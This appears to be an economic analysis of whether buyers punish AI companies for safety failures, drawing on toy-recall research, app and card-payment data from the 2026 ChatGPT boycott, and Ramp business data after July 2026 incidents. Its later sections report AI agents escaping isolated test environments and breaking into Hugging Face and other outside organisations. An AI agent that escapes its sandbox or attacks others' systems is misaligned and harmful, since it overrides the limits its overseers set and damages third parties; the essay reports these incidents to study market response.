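Customers may avoid a whole industry after some companies' products prove dangerous. In 2007, the US government recalled an unusually large number of toys, nearly all from China and most because they contained too much lead. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) studied monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007.

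Manufacturers that had recalled a certain type of toy sold about 30% less of that type over Christmas 2007, after adjusting for other factors. But manufacturers with no recalls also sold about 25% less that Christmas than in 2005. The economy is unlikely to explain all of this, since book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43% between 2006 and 2007. Freedman and colleagues again found large losses among manufacturers without recalls in a later version of the study, published in 2012.

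One explanation is that many companies made toys in China, so the recalls gave parents reason to suspect lead in toys that nobody had recalled. In an October 2007 poll, 45% of Americans said they would avoid toys from China. Freedman and colleagues could not tell whether people did avoid them, because their data included too few toys made elsewhere.

Manufacturers with recalls sold more of their other types of toy than manufacturers without recalls did. Parents may have seen no connection between, say, a painted train and a plastic rattle, or may not have realised that the same company made both. Large companies may also have promoted their unaffected products to make up for the loss. Whatever the reason, some careful manufacturers lost sales while less careful ones avoided some of the losses.

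A serious accident at one AI company could make buyers distrust its rivals too. That distrust would be justified if the cause was a training method that every developer uses. Buyers would have less reason to suspect rival models if the company had skipped a standard test, but a customer who knows little about AI may not see the difference. When buyers blame the whole industry, their only alternative is to stop using AI, so a business that depends on it may have to keep using it despite its fears.

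Toys are easier to give up than software that a business uses every day, so the 25% fall is a poor forecast for AI. Customers in other industries have also reacted differently. Freedman and colleagues cite research in which a car recall reduced sales of similar cars from other manufacturers, but they also cite a study that found airline crashes had little or no effect on demand.

### Will AI companies compete on safety?

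A company can attract customers by being safer than its rivals. Volvo, for example, built much of its reputation on safety, and car buyers can compare crash-test ratings before they choose. AI companies have good reason to try this too. Egan and colleagues expect close substitutes to limit what providers can charge, and a company that customers saw as safer might be able to charge somewhat more.

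However, cars pass the four tests more easily than AI models. Independent testers crash them in the same way and publish the results, and a safer car usually drives just as well. Buyers also get much of the benefit themselves, because crash ratings mostly describe how well a car protects the people inside it. A heavy car can protect its own passengers while doing more damage to others. AI companies that compete on safety will probably also start with the buyer's own risks, such as leaks of confidential data, and have less reason to advertise protection against an epidemic or an attack on a stranger's network.

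The opposing argument is that a company taking longer to make its product safe will lose customers to a faster rival. Two facts support this: switching rises around new models, and Anthropic gets most of its revenue from its newest models. The faster company may even gain a reputation for safety. Choi and colleagues note that, in their model, an early product that has survived on the market has proved safe, while a late arrival may still be risky. A reckless but lucky company could therefore look more trustworthy than a careful one that has just launched.

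But low retention makes a delay less damaging. Suppose a rival wins 100,000 subscribers while a careful company spends three more months on testing. At the rates Egan and colleagues estimate, between 55,000 and 80,000 of those subscribers would cancel within a year. The careful company would have lost some revenue, but it could then compete for the customers who left with a newer product.

A delay could cost an AI company more when its customers are businesses. If the company isn't ready when a bank chooses a supplier, it may have to wait years for another chance, because the bank won't want to repeat the work of switching. But a bank that spends months testing each model may barely notice if one arrives a few weeks late.

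Both arguments depend on whether buyers can see what the extra time achieved. If three months of work reduce leaks and an independent test confirms it, the company can win back some of the sales it missed. If the work reduces a rare danger that no customer can observe, the company loses three months of sales and its product looks no better than its rival's at launch.

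## Two tests from 2026: the boycott of ChatGPT and the break-ins by AI agents

Two events in 2026 gave customers a reason to leave OpenAI. In February, it signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and some consumers boycotted ChatGPT. In July, its AI agents broke into another company's systems. Nobody can observe how many customers OpenAI would have had without these events, but records of what people installed, cancelled and paid for are still better evidence of their sensitivity to safety risks than surveys are.

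### What the four conditions predict for the boycott

OpenAI's agreement changed who could use its models and for what, but it did not change ChatGPT, so a subscriber on 28 February was as likely to get a bad answer as the day before. The people most at risk were those the military might attack or watch. Some American users may have feared surveillance, but the typical customer faced little risk.

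The other three conditions favoured a strong response. Customers had no audit to read, but news of the agreement was much easier to understand than a system card. More Americans supported limits on the military's use of AI than opposed them. Claude was an unusually convenient alternative because it was free to try, took minutes to install and came from the company that had just refused the Pentagon's terms.

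If customers cared only about their own risk, demand should hardly have changed. If many cared about harm to others, they could easily act on it, and most of those who left should have chosen Claude. Either way, easy gestures such as one-star reviews should have been more common than customers leaving for good.

### The first four days

The best-known figure comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app usage. Its analyst Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday 27 to Saturday 28 February, almost quadrupling. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* credits TechCrunch with first publishing the data. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged about three times their level in the previous 30 days.

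Lee does not say how many people uninstalled the app, so the percentage could represent a small loss. If one user in 2,000 deletes the app on a normal day, OpenAI would lose 0.6% of its users over four days at three times that rate, instead of the usual 0.2%.

The app's US daily users fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but its use probably dips every weekend because many people use ChatGPT for work or study. Compared with the previous week, daily users were down by only 2%, and visits to the website were down by 17%. Lee gives 23 February, a Monday, as the earlier date for both comparisons, so even these falls may include a weekend dip.

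Reports disagree about when Claude overtook ChatGPT, partly because they describe different rankings. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) says that Claude took first place in US downloads on Saturday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also used Sensor Tower's data, reports that Claude led among iPhone apps from Saturday and across all phones on Monday 2 March. Lee also says that Monday was the first day Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT.

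Analytics companies' estimates also differ. Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites Similarweb's estimates of 312,210 downloads for ChatGPT and 185,510 for Claude on Sunday. Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT's downloads rose by almost 4% that day, while Sensor Tower estimates that they fell by 5%. Both companies found that Claude's downloads grew very quickly.

Claude's US downloads had already risen by 37% on Friday, the day Trump banned it from federal agencies and OpenAI announced its agreement. Some of the people who downloaded it were probably curious about Anthropic or wanted to support it, and were not reacting to OpenAI. Claude's downloads rose by another 51% on Saturday, while downloads of Google's Gemini grew by 9% over the same period.

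This supports the prediction that people would look for the company that had refused. Under the logit model, about six times as many of them would have gone to Gemini as to Claude, because Gemini had about 25% of the US market for chatbot apps in February and Claude had 4%.

Claude's surge is a poor guide to ChatGPT's losses because ChatGPT had 60 times as many mobile users, by Lee's estimate. If 1% of them had installed Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by up to 60%. DesignRush's *Anthropic's Pentagon Contract Fallout* reports that calls to quit ChatGPT drew more than 1.5 million users, but doesn't specify what they did. Even if all of them had left, OpenAI would have lost about 0.2% of the roughly 900 million users it had at the time.

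### Whether the change lasted

Card payments are better evidence of commitment than downloads. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026) describes how the company Indagari analyzed payments by about 28 million US consumers. Claude gained paying subscribers in record numbers in January and February, and former subscribers returned in record numbers in February. But OpenAI was still gaining new paying subscribers rapidly.

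The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) describes a later analysis by Indagari that runs to mid-May. Claude's paying customers in the sample had increased by about 75% since January, and the gains continued after a spike in March. Anthropic told TechCrunch in March that its paid subscriptions had already more than doubled since the start of the year, but that figure counts all its subscribers, while Indagari's sample includes only some American ones.

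Claude therefore kept growing, but this does not show that the people who joined in protest stayed. Market Business News reports that consumers who pay for AI often switch or cancel. Some of the protesters may therefore have left by May, while other people joined for different reasons. Only records of the same people over time could separate the two groups.

Most of Claude's new users apparently kept using ChatGPT. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the share of Claude users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May, when it should have fallen if the newcomers had abandoned ChatGPT. Apptopia concludes that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users.

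ChatGPT's daily mobile users in the United States fell by 12% between January and May, but a boycott is only one possible cause. Microsoft's Copilot lost 60% of its daily users, the total for all chatbot apps had fallen for two months in a row, and Gemini grew by 13%.

According to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds*, ChatGPT's apps passed a billion monthly users worldwide in May, and ChatGPT's market share fell below 50% in March. Although the March date would fit a boycott, ChatGPT's share had already been shrinking for months. Its US share among the seven leading chatbot apps fell from 57% to 42% between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Apptopia data cited by Digiday.

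### Advertising, new products and the boycott

Claude was growing quickly before the boycott. It ranked 124th among free iPhone apps in the United States on 28 January. By 22 February, five days before OpenAI's agreement, it was within about 20 places of the top. The New Consumer, using a different set of card data, dates the turning point in consumer spending on Claude to around the end of 2025.

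Several things besides the dispute could explain this growth. Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI's decision to show ads in ChatGPT. It also released new tools for programming and office work, including Claude Cowork in January. Around the time of the boycott, it began letting users import their stored memories from another chatbot, which made switching easier.

TechCrunch found the sharpest rise in new subscribers between the first press reports of the dispute in late January and 26 February, when Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demands. This period ended before OpenAI signed anything. It also included the Super Bowl and the weeks after the launch of Cowork, so the dates cannot show how much of the growth came from the dispute.

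Business customers are easier to track. Ramp manages cards and bills for more than 70,000 US companies, and its monthly Ramp AI Index gives the share of them that pay each AI provider. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share rose from 16.7% to 19.5% in January. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that it reached 24.4% in February, while OpenAI's share fell by 1.5 points, the largest monthly fall for any provider until then. OpenAI announced its agreement on the evening of February 27, so the boycott cannot have caused more than a small part of that fall.

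An apparent delayed effect in April is also doubtful. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that OpenAI's share had dropped another 2.9 points, to 32.3%. But a month later, AI Directory put OpenAI's share at 39.5% for May and called this roughly flat from April. That would be a large rise if April's figure was still 32.3%, so Ramp must have revised its estimates. Changes within a single edition of Ramp's index are more reliable than changes between editions published months apart.

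### Did users object to an unsafe model or to a wrong use?

Anthropic had argued partly on safety grounds, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A ChatGPT user who believed this could reasonably worry that OpenAI's models would also fail and kill the wrong people. That user would be sensitive to a safety risk that strangers bear. Other users may have objected to military surveillance, however accurate, or to any cooperation with the Trump administration. A count of uninstalls does not show which of these reasons a user had.

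Anthropic's conduct that week suggests that most people were not responding to safety in general. Digiday points out that the company had just dropped a firm pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee that they were safe. That pledge arguably mattered more to Claude's safety than the dispute with the Pentagon did, yet Claude's downloads soared. Digiday argues that the public responds to "the fight it can see — not the fine print it can't". This is consistent with most safety information being hard for customers to see, but it also means that a company can gain customers by taking a public stand on ethics while weakening a less visible commitment.

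OpenAI's response also addressed how its models are used, not how likely they are to fail. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" its announcement. *State of AI* (Benaich, 2026) reports that he then described amendments that bar the government from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

Altman acted within days, before OpenAI could know how many customers it would lose for good. The protest may therefore have influenced the company through bad publicity more than through lost sales. OpenAI was also gaining government customers. By 4 March, the State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services had switched to it from Anthropic.

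Some people may have chosen Claude to signal something about themselves. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thought Anthropic had become "cool", and noted that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had publicly started using Claude after the backlash. In Ramp's February data, about 70% of first-time business buyers choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI picked Anthropic, although Kharazian considered OpenAI's programming tool cheaper and about as good. He compared the choice to the colour of message bubbles on an iPhone, which some people treat as a badge of identity.

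If customers use an AI model as a badge, a company with a reputation for caution may be able to charge more. But the higher price depends on that reputation, and a change of fashion could end it even if the model stayed just as safe.

### What the four conditions predict for the break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR and others later published reports on the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Meta and Google later disclosed incidents of their own.

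These incidents, unlike the agreement with the Pentagon, were evidence about safety risk in the strict sense, because AI agents had taken harmful actions that nobody authorised. Buyers could also read detailed outside reports about them, but the reports described tests of unreleased or specially configured systems, so a business could not easily tell from them how likely its own agent was to misbehave.

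Most customers had little at stake, because the victims were mostly not customers. Suppose a business believes that its agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of breaking into another company and doing $10 million of damage, and that it would have to pay a tenth of that. Its expected loss is $100 a year. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, which is almost $20,000 a year for a firm with 100 employees. The extra risk would be equivalent to a price rise of about 0.5%.

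Customers also had no obviously safer alternative, since OpenAI's main rivals had suffered such incidents too. The problem may have looked specific to OpenAI for a short time in late July, before Anthropic's disclosure. After that, it looked more like a risk shared by the industry. Widespread worry about AI could have made some customers more attentive to that risk, but if the whole industry shared it, they could avoid it only by giving up AI or by limiting what their agents could do.

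The four conditions therefore predict little change in OpenAI's market share relative to Anthropic's, and at most a small decline in overall AI use. Anthropic's S-1 warned of a loss of trust in the whole industry, which would be worse, but a prospectus lists risks without estimating their likelihood.

### How business customers responded

The Ramp AI Index shows no large loss of customers after the break-ins. The table's figures for June, the last full month before the attack, come from Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). The July figures come from Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, and the August and September figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* and Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. Kharazian gives the October figures.

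| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

OpenAI's share did slightly better after the attack than in June, the month before, when it fell by a tenth of a point. The gap between the two companies was 2.9 points in June and 4.2 in October, but it was narrower in September, just after the outside reports on Hugging Face appeared. These figures don't suggest that businesses moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of the break-ins.

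A comparison with the previous year is less reliable because Ramp has revised its figures. For October 2025, Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* first reported 35.8% for OpenAI and 14.3% for Anthropic. Whatever the revised figures are, nearly all of Anthropic's gain came before the attack.

Businesses did not give up AI either. The share that paid for any AI rose from 55.9% in September to 56.8% in October. The share had grown more slowly in August, by 0.4 points, but Ramp's economists had already seen signs that the market was nearing saturation.

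Some businesses could have turned to open-weight models, which they can run under their own control. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share using platforms that offer such models rose from 5.8% in June to 6.4% in August, or about 0.3 points a month. It had risen almost as fast in the first half of the year, from 4.5% in January, so the break-ins do not seem to have sped up the growth. Most users of these platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic in June.

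SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gained more quickly, with its share rising from 4% in July to 6.3% in October. Kharazian credits its programming tool and a popular consumer agent. Some customers could in principle have chosen it because they distrusted the larger providers, but more than two points of the rise came in October alone, long after the attack.

### Spending, contracts and revenue

Spending did fall in August, the first full month after the attack. Ramp initially estimated that the top 1% of businesses had spent 9.7% less per employee than in July. Kharazian offered two main explanations: many engineers take holidays in August, and AI had become cheaper. The average price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that providers charge for, had fallen by 41% since March.

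Usage is a better measure here than spending, because a customer who fears what an agent might do should use it less, whatever it costs. Ramp Economics Lab reports that businesses bought more tokens while their spending stalled. Part of the increase may have come from customer service chatbots, which can do less damage than agents that write and run code. But Kharazian noted in November that engineering teams were also using more AI.

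Long contracts probably do not explain why so few customers left. Businesses that had signed or seen contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic told Kharazian that customers had more bargaining power and that the terms were not particularly restrictive. They were describing discounts and spending commitments. Customers could also have demanded tighter limits on agents or a promise to report incidents, but such demands might never appear in public data.

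Over the same summer, business customers did win a contract change from Anthropic when its data retention rule threatened their own confidential files. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Kharazian, who blamed data retention as well as price for the disappointing uptake of Fable 5. Kharazian also reported that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers in the third quarter, the same quarter in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He credited the growth to the quality of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

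Price also seems to have mattered a great deal. Ramp Economics Lab found that Fable 5, which cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month. The customers in these data evidently could change their behaviour when a product cost too much or endangered their own data, so inertia alone is unlikely to explain their muted response to the break-ins.

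An earlier event suggests the same thing. In June, the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a suspected security weakness, but Anthropic's share of business customers still rose by 1.4 percentage points that month. Customers may have doubted the government's claim, since Anthropic disputed it, or decided that a risk of cyberattacks on others was not their problem.

Revenue figures are a poor way to settle the matter. Anthropic's revenue grew much more slowly in the third quarter than before, which fits the timing of the break-ins, but the retention rule, unpopular models and OpenAI's strong new model could also explain the slowdown. It is also hard to tell from total revenue which company gained, because Anthropic reports its annualised revenue before paying the partners that run its models, while OpenAI reports what is left afterwards (Evans, 2026). If a customer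 paid $100 through such a partner and the partner kept $20, Anthropic would count $100 and OpenAI $80.

The two companies' annualised revenue is also a recent period's sales scaled up to a year, so it can change quickly. Ramp's data allow a fairer comparison, although they cover only its own customers. In October, businesses' spending on tokens grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

### What the business data could miss

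Businesses may have responded in ways that Ramp's index cannot detect. The index counts a business as an OpenAI customer whether it spends $20 or $20 million. In October, the shares of businesses paying OpenAI and Anthropic added up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI. At least 28.6% of businesses must therefore have paid both companies, which is at least 70% of OpenAI's customers. Any of them could have moved its riskiest work to Anthropic and kept one OpenAI subscription without changing the index.

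The index also gives little weight to the customers who spend the most. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. If ten of the largest had halved their spending because of the break-ins, OpenAI would have noticed, but its share of businesses would not have changed. Technology companies are also overrepresented among Ramp's customers, and many very large firms use other services to manage their spending. A cautious bank or hospital may have reacted more strongly than a typical Ramp customer.

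The result is harder to interpret because OpenAI cut prices and released better models in the months after the break-ins. If these improvements alone would have raised its share by two points and the break-ins lowered it by one, the index would show a gain of one point, about what OpenAI gained between June and October. The figures could therefore hide a small loss of customers, but hiding a large loss would take an equally large gain.

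A business may also take months to respond. If a company reviews its suppliers once a year, a break-in in July might affect a contract it renews the following spring. The company might also keep the same supplier but give its agents fewer permissions or make staff approve their actions, which would cost OpenAI little revenue.
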